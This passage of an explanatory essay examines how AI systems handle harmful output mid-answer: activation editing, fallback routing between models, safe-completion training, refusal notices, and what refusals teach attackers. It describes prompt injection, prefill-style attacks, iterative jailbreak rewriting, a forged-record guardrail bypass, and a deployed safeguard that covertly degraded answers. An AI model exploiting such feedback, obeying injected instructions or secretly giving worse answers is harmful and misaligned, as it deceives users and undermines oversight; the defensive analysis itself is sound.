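| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 85.4% → 59.2% | 30.7% → 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 76.6% → 11.0% | 84.8% → 85.6% |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 84.1% → 43.5% | 23.3% → 23.4% |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 79.5% → 24.9% | 50.2% → 51.4% |

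Refusals hardly changed. A cruder method, which pushes every activation in one general "refusal" direction, eliminated harmful answers but raised refusals on the safe prompts in the first row from 24.9 to 96.5 percent. Reminding the model in its prompt to respond responsibly reduced harm on WildGuard about as much as TRACE did for Qwen and Llama, but raised refusals by 5 to 8 percentage points.

Safe answers can change even when the refusal rate stays steady. In Qwen's answers to WildGuard prompts, TRACE edited about 63 percent of the tokens when the prompt was harmful and about 11 percent when it was safe. At the lower rate, a 200-token answer about storing bleach would have about 22 edited tokens, and the user could get a slightly different recommendation without seeing a refusal.

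The fluency results were mixed too. Garg and colleagues set limits on repetition, on how improbable the text became, on the share of tokens edited and on failures in safe answers. Three of the six combinations in the table met every limit, and the others each missed one. They acknowledge that some of the reduction in harm may come from worse text rather than safer text. A harmful procedure that becomes ungrammatical can count as a success in this kind of test, much as it does with rerouting.

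TRACE records the harmful concept and its replacement for each edit, which should help a developer investigate a complaint. But the record is only partly readable. Another language model could give consistent names to 53 percent of the common concepts, and only 79 of 283 edited harmful answers contained an edit that replaced a concept labelled harmful with one labelled harmless.

Both SafeRI and TRACE need access to the model's activations, so a company that uses somebody else's model through an API can't add them. The company can instead pass the request to a different model.

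### How Anthropic hands an answer to another model

A developer who uses Anthropic's API can set it to retry refused requests on a fallback model. In the default mode the API picks the fallback model according to the type of harm, or lets the refusal stand if Anthropic recommends none. The developer can instead name up to three models for the API to try in order. On a streamed answer, the handoff works as follows:

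1. The first model writes the storage advice and starts the dangerous sentence. The classifier fires.
2. The API closes that piece of text and inserts a marker that names both models and gives the category of the refusal.
3. The second model receives the conversation and the partial text, and continues on the same stream. It doesn't get the first model's private reasoning.
4. When the user sends another message, the app returns the text and the marker but removes the first model's reasoning and any unfinished tool call, meaning a request for the app to run a program that never produced a result.

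When a response isn't streamed, the API omits the partial text. The second model doesn't receive that text either, and answers the original request from the beginning.

Later messages in the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic says this avoids paying for an attempt that would predictably fail. The API identifies the conversation by a fingerprint of its earlier text, so a new conversation starts with the stronger model. The routing isn't guaranteed, so an app has to handle a conversation that goes back to the stronger model sooner.

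This rule is sensible after a correct alarm, but after a false one, a householder who then asks for help with a tax form may get the weaker model for that too. The developer may not notice, because no model declined the later requests and so their answers carry no handoff marker. The only signs are the model's name and an entry in the usage record. Even in the first streamed answer, the opening event names the model the app requested, so an app that reads only that event attributes the answer to the wrong model.

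Anthropic's products have shown a switch between models in different ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 launched, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. In its apps, Anthropic also lets users edit and retry a blocked message, or manually send it to a less capable model.

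If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal with a suggested model to try directly. The customer pays for both attempts when the first one stops partway through.

As of late November 2026, these rules applied to Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 has no fallback on Anthropic's side, so the app must arrange the retry. Anthropic's guide didn't yet mention Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that model also has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Developers moving to it should check the API's list of permitted fallback models for it instead of assuming that the old routing still applies.

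### When a weaker model is safer

The argument for redirecting to a weaker model is that it can do less damage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain high-risk requests to Opus 4.8 because the older model lacked the reasoning ability to complete them. If that is right, it matters less whether the older model refuses.

The argument only works for harms that require unusual ability. Finding a way into a well-defended computer system does, but explaining which cleaning products produce a toxic gas doesn't. For the kitchen-sink answer, a weaker model is safer only if it is more likely to refuse or redirect. The comparison depends on two quantities:

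harm left = probability of complying × harm done by the answer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stronger model complies with 10 percent of dangerous requests and the weaker one with 40 percent. If the stronger model's answer to a request for a difficult cyberattack would do 20 units of harm and the weaker one's would do 2, handing the request to the weaker model lowers the expected harm from 2 units to 0.8. If the request is for a simple poison that both models can describe equally well, and either answer would do 20 units of harm, the handoff raises the expected harm from 2 units to 8.

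Tests of Fable 5.1 show both patterns. They involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to get the model to follow them. In a benchmark of 1,804 such attacks reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), 23 percent of runs fell back to Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs on Opus 4.8 and 4 of 5,471 on Fable 5.1, practically the same rate.

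In a coding test where the attacker could adapt, with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, 9.26 percent of attempts succeeded. The software commentator paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, served 95 percent of those requests, and that none of the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The success rate on the fallback model was therefore about 9.7 percent. For Fable 5.1, no successes in 369 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 percent. Some of the gap may arise because the classifier sends the most dangerous-looking requests to the fallback model, but the gap is still large enough that the choice of fallback model looks important.

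Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its wider alignment tests. In a passage that paddo quotes, it reports that Fable 5.1 behaves slightly worse with fallbacks than without them, because the weaker fallback models answer some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

Less capable models aren't necessarily more vulnerable to attack. In the same coding test, attacks on Sonnet 5, a lower-tier model than Opus, succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. A provider should therefore choose a fallback for each type of harm by testing both what the model can do and how often attacks on it succeed. The structure of Anthropic's default routing suits this approach, since the fallback depends on the category and is sometimes a refusal instead of another model.

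For an innocent user, fallback is usually much better than a halt, because they still get an answer. The drawback is the difference in quality between the original model and the fallback. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. They are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered its earlier cybersecurity filters. According to paddo, none of the tasks was about cybersecurity; he infers that Opus 4.8 took over and did worse. With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. The users who lose out are those whose work happens to resemble an attack, and they will tend to have the hardest problems, where the stronger model is most useful.

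### The risk of continuing from a harmful opening

A streamed handoff is risky because the second model inherits the text that triggered the detector. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a few harmful tokens at the start of a response were often enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat give a harmful answer. In the kitchen example, the second model might receive an answer that ends with "To produce this gas on purpose, you", and the most natural way to continue that sentence is to give the method.

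Anthropic treats a similar situation as dangerous in its own testing. Its system card describes a technique in which a tester writes the start of a harmful answer as if the model had written it, then lets the model finish. Anthropic calls this more powerful than inserting complete harmful answers earlier in the conversation, and has generally not let outside users do it since Opus 4.6. A streamed fallback may recreate part of that situation inside Anthropic's system, with the stronger model writing the opening. The comparison isn't exact, because an attacker can choose the most effective opening, while a classifier may stop the answer before it contains much harm. Current models have probably also had far more training to resist this technique than Llama-2 had.

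There is also some tension in Anthropic's advice to developers. Anthropic tells them to discard the partial text after a refusal with no fallback, but with a streamed fallback, that text stays in the answer and the next model continues from it.

| | Streamed answer | Answer sent all at once |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model sees | The request and the partial text | The request only |
| Safe advice already written | Kept | Lost, unless the second model writes it again |
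| Harmful text before the alarm | Stays in the answer | Left out of the answer |
| Pull towards continuing the harm | Present | Absent |

A provider could get most of both advantages by giving the second model only the text through the last safe sentence. If a buffer is holding back the most recent second of text, the system can delete the dangerous words before the user or the second model sees them. The householder would keep the storage advice, and the second model would start a fresh sentence. As with local backtracking, the difficulty is that the system has to locate where the harm began. When it can't find that point, starting again from the request is safer, and avoiding a severe harm justifies the delay.

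The provider also has to keep checking the second model's output. Otherwise an attacker could deliberately set off the first alarm to reach a model with fewer restrictions.

### Training models to give the safest useful answer

All of these methods need a good answer to redirect to. "I can't help with that" is safe but of little use to a worried householder. To address this, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. It trains the model to give as much help as the safety rules allow.

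Earlier OpenAI models learned to comply or refuse based mostly on what a request implied about the user's intentions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this goes wrong. They asked o3, an older model, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework compound remotely. It gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a reworded version that sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* includes a version of this example in which GPT-5 declined to give the numbers but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

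The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without operational detail, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The final reward is the product:

reward = h × s

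Helpfulness can be indirect, so a clear refusal with good alternatives can score well. The safety score falls with the severity of the violation, so a borderline detail costs less than a complete recipe. With invented scores, possible answers to an ambiguous question about toxic gases might be rated like this:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full procedure for making the gas | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
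| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Which products to keep apart, and what to do after exposure | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| The same advice with a hint about quantities | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Because the scores multiply, the model can't make up for a serious violation by being very helpful. It also gains little from refusing everything.

To isolate the effect of this reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intentions and about equally safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the other version's.

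Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, reached broadly similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they judged 90 percent of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

The remaining unsafe answers were also milder. Among unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The controlled comparison showed a shift in the same direction, and it is better evidence for the method because GPT-5 Thinking and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training. Milder answers matter when an alarm comes late, because the text that leaks before it takes effect will be less dangerous.

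Safe-completion training doesn't directly teach a model to recover from a bad start, because the model practises on answers it writes from the beginning. Qi and colleagues identified the same gap in refusal training. The activation classifiers in OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 can cover part of this gap by stopping the answer.

The standard for the replacement text does carry over. Developers could use a safe-completion model to write the continuations that SafeRI learns from, or as the fallback model for harms that don't require much ability. They could also start a model partway through a harmful answer, as Self-ReSET does with reasoning, and use the helpfulness and safety scores to reward what it writes next.

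The reward would need to score only the text after the alarm, with a separate penalty for the harmful opening if the model wrote it itself. When the whole answer is scored, an opening that contains a full recipe makes both the safety score and the reward zero, whether the model then gives first-aid advice or another recipe, so training would not favor the advice.

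## What to tell the user

If a system cuts an answer short, it can tell the user so, explain why, suggest what to do next, or stay silent. Experiments on refusals give some idea of how people react to different wordings. The strongest evidence about silence comes from June 2026, when Anthropic released a model that deliberately gave some users worse answers without telling them, then reversed the policy within days.

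### How people react to different refusals

People dislike short refusals that come without a reason. In *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared four styles of denial, with one study of requests that a model couldn't fulfil for technical reasons and another of requests that policy ruled out. Participants found the brief, unexplained style significantly more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that steered them towards something else.

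Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added a reply that helps only in part. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each put eight questions to simulated chatbots, whose replies GPT-4o had written in advance. Participants played a harmless role for four of the questions and a malicious one for the other four. For example, a participant asking for interesting experiments with household chemicals played either a science teacher planning a lesson or someone who wanted to cause dangerous reactions at home.

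After each reply, participants rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings. The sample replies below are invented but follow the researchers' definitions.

| Type of reply | Example for the household chemicals question | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Three experiments with quantities and steps | Best |
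| Partial compliance | "Many household substances react in interesting ways, depending on conditions" | Best of the four refusals |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because some of these reactions are dangerous" | In between |
| Redirection | "I can't give specifics, but I can suggest some science education sites" | In between, slightly below an explained refusal |
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that" | Worst |

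Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered ratings more than twice as much as partial compliance did on every positive quality measured.

People playing a malicious role also preferred full answers. When the chatbot refused them, they reacted more negatively than people playing a harmless role whom it refused by mistake. If real users behave the same way, an angry complaint is poor evidence of a false alarm. But the participants were acting, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how well they kept to their roles.

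The best predictor of the ratings was how well the reply matched what the participant thought the chatbot should share. This suggests a product could make refusals less frustrating by explaining its limits in advance. The evidence is weak, though, because participants rated the match at the same time as everything else, and someone annoyed by a reply may mark it down on every scale.

### When explanations stop helping

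An explanation seems to help only if refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group never saw a refusal. The others saw either two or four, with or without a reason. The remaining answers were half true and half deliberately false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and gave the refusals these average scores:

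| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points with two refusals, but with four the rise was small enough to be chance. The system said only that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information, and it never suggested what to do next. A more useful explanation might still raise satisfaction after four refusals.

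The refusals didn't seem to lower people's opinion of the other answers. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained ones. Replacing two replies that average 3.38 with two that score 1.91 lowers the overall average by 0.16 (2/18 × 1.47), which is nearly the whole gap. The groups' ratings of the system as a whole didn't differ significantly, except that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did.

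Most users of a real product get false alarms much less often than in two replies out of 18, so a sentence of explanation is probably worth including. The chemistry student who gets several false alarms in an afternoon is closer to the group with four refusals. Better wording may not help that student much, who needs a more accurate detector.

These refusals were admissions of ignorance, unrelated to safety. Earlier work that Nahar and colleagues cite found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds, so a safety notice could score even lower.

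None of these experiments interrupted an answer partway. Nahar and colleagues revealed their text gradually, with a typewriter effect, but every answer ran to its end. Anyone who designs a notice for a half-finished answer is extrapolating from reactions to complete replies. An interruption could well feel different, because the user already has some useful text and has to work out whether it is complete and whether to trust it. The effect may also last beyond that moment. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), on mental health support, treats refusals as experiences that develop over a conversation.

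### Why satisfaction is a poor guide to honesty

The partial replies that participants preferred were deliberately vague. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to make them appear cooperative and to leave out any statement that it was refusing or withholding something. They describe the result as an illusion of compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word refusals, summarises the finding as a preference for safe general information with the harmful details withheld. This summary omits the concealment, which may partly explain why the replies scored well.

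Participants rated partial compliance as more transparent than a flat refusal, even though only the refusal makes it clear that the model is withholding help. Nothing in the partial reply indicated that anything was missing, so participants couldn't take the omission into account in their ratings.

The experiment also can't separate the value of the information from the effect of hiding the gap. That would require testing a reply with the same general information and a plain statement that the rest is missing. OpenAI's safe completions, such as GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question, are close to this. Until someone compares the two versions, these results are evidence for giving partial help, but not for hiding that it is partial.

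Nahar and colleagues found a similar preference. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The researchers warn that a model trained on such ratings could learn to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know. A developer who chose notices by satisfaction alone could end up with none, since a confident bad answer scores better than an honest refusal until someone acts on it, and participants in these experiments didn't have to act on the answers.

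### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on frontier AI models. When the classifier for frontier AI development flagged a request, Fable 5 still answered, but less well, and the user was not notified. In Anthropic's apps, a request flagged by any of the other classifiers went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notification.

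Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. It named three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- steering vectors, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small number of weights, as SafeRI does with its adapter

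The safeguard targeted requests about systems for training large models and about AI chip design. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

Anthropic said the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe this danger was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some people to break them.

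Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

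A narrow hidden safeguard could cause fewer false alarms for the innocent majority than a broad visible one. When users see every block, they can reword a request until it gets through. The developer then has to extend the safeguard to cover the rewordings, and each extension catches more innocent people. Users are less likely to test a safeguard this way if they don't notice it.

But each hidden false alarm can do far more damage. A researcher who sees a notice loses a few minutes and tries another model, while one who unknowingly receives bad advice about a training run could lose a week of work and a lot of computing time. A visible safeguard that wrongly flagged five times as many people would still do less harm overall if each hidden mistake were more than five times as harmful. Anthropic had also described the safeguard in a public document, so a competitor who read it would know to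 compare Fable 5's answers with another model's.

Concealment also affects people whose requests the safeguard never touches. Suppose that 10,000 of every million requests concern AI development, and that the 300 degraded requests are all among them. If the model answers 10 percent of the other 9,700 badly through ordinary error, developers will get 970 accidental bad answers and 300 deliberate ones. Any developer who gets a bad answer then has to allow for a chance of about 24 percent that it was deliberate. The 10,000 and the 10 percent are invented, but many more people have reason to be suspicious than the 0.03 percent whose requests are degraded.

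### The reaction and the reversal

According to Goldman, the critics mainly argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and writes Interconnects, objected to losing access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

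Making the safeguard visible addresses the complaint about secrecy, but some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that people researching diseases such as Alzheimer's would get worse help with the AI parts of their work.

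Anthropic announced the change by June 10, the day after the release, and revised the system card on June 11. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for a refusal. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, which fits its earlier claim that visible safeguards can't be as narrow as hidden ones.

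The restriction on frontier development stayed. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, supported the restriction and considered Anthropic's reasons for it legitimate, but still called the initial secrecy a serious mistake.

Hidden degradation was also difficult to build. In the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5, the same underlying model. The version Anthropic launched didn't increase those signs. In interviews about the safeguards, Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still raised some concerns.

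### The duty to say that help is reduced

The hidden safeguard conflicted with a standard Anthropic had already published. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that when Claude helps with a task, it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best available.

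Claude should be open about the fact that it isn't helping, but it may keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". Even when a company that builds on Claude restricts what it can discuss, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. If somebody's life may be at risk, Claude should also give basic safety information or refer the user to emergency services.

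A person who gets a fluent reply will normally assume that the model tried to help. If the system has secretly made the reply worse, the person may act on that false assumption even though every sentence in the reply is true. Anthropic adds that because Claude talks to so many people, a deception that looks justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

Anthropic did disclose the safeguard, but in a 319-page system card. Users can't identify which answer to distrust from a general warning, even an honest one.

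The duty also has to apply to the software around the model. In *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the research organisation Forethought points out that Anthropic could leave Claude's training targets unchanged and still deploy a system that breaks the rule. For example, a classifier could detect a subject, and other software could then alter the prompt or the model's activations. The model may be doing its best under those conditions, and so in a sense not sandbagging, but the user gets the same bad answer.

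Anthropic says on the web page introducing *Claude's Constitution* that it aims to keep its other guidance and its training consistent with the document. It also promises to be open, for example in system cards, about behaviour that departs from its intentions. The consistency aim doesn't clearly cover software added after training, and Anthropic could argue that mentioning the safeguard in a system card kept the promise.

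Forethought is more worried about what others could do with the same technique. A company could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favour a particular government. It could limit the change to one political party or one person, and quickly reverse it. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Once the tools existed, governments might press companies to use them this way.

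Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to secretly degrade or alter answers under certain conditions, and that they prominently disclose any interventions that do so. They could also publish a "system spec" describing the behaviour of the whole deployed system, not only the model. An employee who discovered a violation could then point to a clear promise. Forethought concedes that such pledges give rather weak protection and expects that outside verification will have to follow.

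A strict pledge would also affect some methods for redirecting an answer. SafeRI's correction usually tells the reader that the answer is changing course, but TRACE edits even harmless answers without telling the reader. TRACE is meant to make answers safer, not worse, but a user whose harmless answer loses a useful detail is in much the same position as Fable 5's users were. A short label on heavily edited answers would largely meet the duty.

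### What silence costs an innocent user

A model that outputs gibberish, stops without a notice or secretly degrades its answer gives the user no explanation, but the user is more likely to realise something is wrong in some of these cases than in others.

Nobody would follow gibberish as advice, even if they took it for a technical fault.

If an answer stops mid-sentence without a notice, the user can easily tell that it was cut off. This is much harder to tell with a filter such as SentGuard, which releases only whole sentences. The text then ends with a full stop, and an unfinished list like the one in the hardware shop's leaflet looks complete. Buffering whole sentences leaks less harmful text but makes a notice more necessary.

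Hidden degradation is designed to go unnoticed. In the kitchen-sink example, a false alarm could cause the safeguard to turn a harmless answer into vague or wrong advice about which products the householder should keep apart, and somebody could get hurt.

The expected-loss rule can give a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose any failure the user notices causes a loss of 4 units, as a halt did in the earlier example, and one they don't notice causes a loss of 20, because they rely on the answer. The chances of noticing are invented.

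| Response to a false alarm | Chance that the user notices | Expected cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 100% | 4 |
| Halt without a notice | 90% | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 |
| Hidden degradation | 10% | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.4 |

Suppose, to favor hidden degradation, that it prevents all the harm when the alarm is right, while a halt with a notice leaves 2 units. The hidden response is better only if 2p is greater than 14.4(1 − p), where p is the chance that the alarm is right, so p must be at least 88 percent. If the harm is ten times larger, the threshold is 42 percent, which is still higher than the 16 percent of alarms that were true in the earlier example.

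If the harm were terrible enough, the threshold would fall below 16 percent, so this arithmetic can't rule out hidden degradation in every case. But it leaves out the suspicion that falls on everyone else's answers. It also depends on the degraded answer being useless to an attacker, and few developers could be sure of that.

Not telling the user about a safeguard is worse when it acts partway through a task, because a program can build on the degraded result for many steps before anyone checks it. A hidden safeguard also distorts testing, because evaluators would record a lower score and attribute it to the model. Fable 5's visible switches at least left a record in the logs.

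### Three notices for the same false alarm

Suppose the householder asks which products under the sink are dangerous together. The model gives its advice on storage and ventilation and lists three pairs to keep apart. It then starts to warn that a fourth pair gives off a toxic gas, and the classifier mistakes the warning for an instruction. The system halts the answer and can show one of these notices:

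- **Error message:** "Something went wrong. Please try again."
- **Bare notice:** "A safety filter stopped this answer."
- **Full notice:** "A safety filter stopped this answer, possibly by mistake. The list of products to keep apart is incomplete. You can ask which products to store separately, or check the labels. If anyone has breathed in fumes, get them into fresh air and call for medical help."

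The error message is misleading, because the filter worked as its developers intended. Its advice to try again is also bad, since the same question will probably set off the same classifier. After two or three attempts the householder may give up and use the three pairs already on the screen.

The bare notice is true and meets the minimum duty, because it shows that the system has withheld something. But the householder may wonder what they did wrong and might not realise that the list is unfinished.

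The full notice corrects the most dangerous misunderstanding, that the list is complete. It states that the filter may be wrong, which avoids accusing an innocent person, and suggests a question that is more likely to work. It leaves out which words triggered the classifier and how close the answer came to the threshold. The app can take the subject of the list from the householder's own question, so an attacker learns nothing new from that part.

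Suppose that asking again successfully costs the householder 1 unit, giving up costs 4, and relying on the incomplete list costs 20. With invented figures for what 100 householders do next, the notices compare like this:

| Notice | Get a full answer | Give up | Rely on the incomplete list | Average cost | Halt rather than redirect if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 20 | 60 | 20 | 6.6 | 41% |
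| Bare notice | 40 | 50 | 10 | 4.4 | 30% |
| Full notice | 80 | 18 | 2 | 1.92 | 10% |

The last column uses the earlier figures for ordinary harm, but replaces the 4 units for a halt with each notice's average loss. With the error message, the system should halt only if the alarm has at least a 41 percent chance of being right, compared with 10 percent for the full notice. Better wording therefore lets a developer halt on weaker alarms, because each mistaken halt does less damage.

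A developer could replace the invented figures with real data by randomly assigning users different notices after real alarms, recording what the users did next, and having people label which alarms were false. This would measure whether users recovered from false alarms, which satisfaction ratings don't. It would also test interrupted answers, which are missing from the refusal studies.

The full notice could still be the wrong choice if it helped attackers enough. At p = 0.16, it loses its advantage over the bare notice once it adds about 13 units to the harm left by each true alarm. For ordinary harm, that would be a rise from 2 units to 15, which is hard to imagine from a notice that contains so little information. If the harm is ten times larger, the rise would be from 20 to 33, which could happen if a hint in the notice helped attackers succeed two-thirds more often.

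## What the response teaches an attacker

A hint in a notice helps an attacker only if the attacker can try again, which most services allow. The attacker can then use each response to plan the next attempt.

### What each response reveals

An attacker can learn that an alarm fired, how far the answer had got, which policy it fired under, and what set it off.

| Response | Does it show that an alarm fired? | When it fired | Category or reason |
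|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in Anthropic's API | Yes, through the stop reason | Yes, from where the text ends | A broad category and a short explanation, or neither |
| Halt in Google's API | Yes, through the finish reason | Roughly, if the app had shown some text | Numerical scores for each type of harm |
| Gibberish | Yes | Where the text stops making sense | None |
| Backtracking behind a buffer | Perhaps, through a short delay | No | None, unless the new text gives one |
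| Safe completion | Only through what is missing | No | Often a reason, in the model's own words |
| Visible fallback | Yes, through the handoff marker | Yes, from the marker's position | The category |
| Hidden degradation | Only if the attacker compares answers | No | None |
| Escalation | Probably, through the wait | Roughly | Whatever the reviewer writes |

The timing of a refusal can be as useful to an attacker as the category. In Anthropic's API, a refusal with no output means the request itself triggered the classifier, while a halt after 150 tokens means the request passed and the answer triggered it. The attacker then knows which of the two to disguise.

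If a model stops without any notice, the attacker still learns that the attempt failed. To hide that, the system has to return something that looks like success, which is why Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards and why some researchers propose fake answers.

### How repeated attempts become guidance

Without feedback, an attacker can only vary a request at random. With feedback, the attacker can keep the changes that got further and drop the rest. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a number on this advantage. They measure how much one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about a hidden property, such as whether an attack will work. This quantity, I, is the mutual information between the reply and the property, in bits. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong, the number of queries N must satisfy:

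N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

For ε = 0.01, the numerator is about 6.6. The attacker needs at least 664 queries if each reply leaks 0.01 bits, and at least 332 if each reply leaks 0.02 bits.

The formula can't be right for very informative replies. A reply that fully revealed a yes-or-no property would contain one bit and settle the question in one query, but the formula gives seven. For weak signals, though, the inverse relationship is plausible, and Kaneko and Baldwin found it in tests on seven models. Attacks that adapted to the replies took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the model's token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw its full reasoning. Attacks that tried a series of rewordings without using the replies gained no such advantage from the extra information.

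None of those signals was a refusal notice, so the numbers don't show how much a policy category helps an attacker. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*. They ran PAIR, the request-rewriting attack, against a filter that refuses malicious requests. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12 percent had succeeded by the first step, 26 percent by the second, 36 percent by the third, 80 percent by the fourth and all of them by the fifth.

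The final 100 percent means little, because Zhao and colleagues left out the attacks that never succeeded. But 44 percent of the successes came at the fourth step, which suggests that the later requests were better. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the first step would have produced the most. Without a comparison group that saw no refusals, the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the refusals.

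### Three messages about a rent payment

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker reads a guardrail's explanations. The guardrail is a language model that approves or rejects each action and reply an agent proposes. When it rejects one, its message goes into a record that the agent, the user and the attacker can read. The attacker can also alter the user's messages before they reach the agent and plant text in the agent's tool results, but the guardrail has a protected copy of the user's original request.

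In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read a file of landlord notices and adjust the rent payment. The genuine notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200. An attacker has added a line telling tenants to pay into a new account. The agent proposes a payment of €1,200 to the attacker's account, and the guardrail rejects it with one of three messages.

| Type of message | Content | What the agent does | What the attacker does |
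|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | "This request can't be completed as-is" | Gives up on the rent increase | Learns only that the payment failed |
| Explanatory | The new account appears only in the notice, and a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | Forges one, and the payment goes through |
| Learned | The last rent payment was €1,100 to the old account, and the request covers the amount but not the recipient | Changes only the amount | Gets no condition to satisfy |

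The explanatory message fails because it describes a test that the attacker can pass with false evidence. The learned message gives the agent the facts needed to correct the payment, without describing any test.

In the recorded runs of this task, the agent completed the rent increase in none of five attempts with the silent message and in four of five with learned messages. In the published example of a success, the agent had confused the rent with a Spotify subscription and had the wrong amount. After the guardrail's message identified the rent payment, the agent corrected both mistakes and did not change the recipient.

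### Training the guardrail against an attacker

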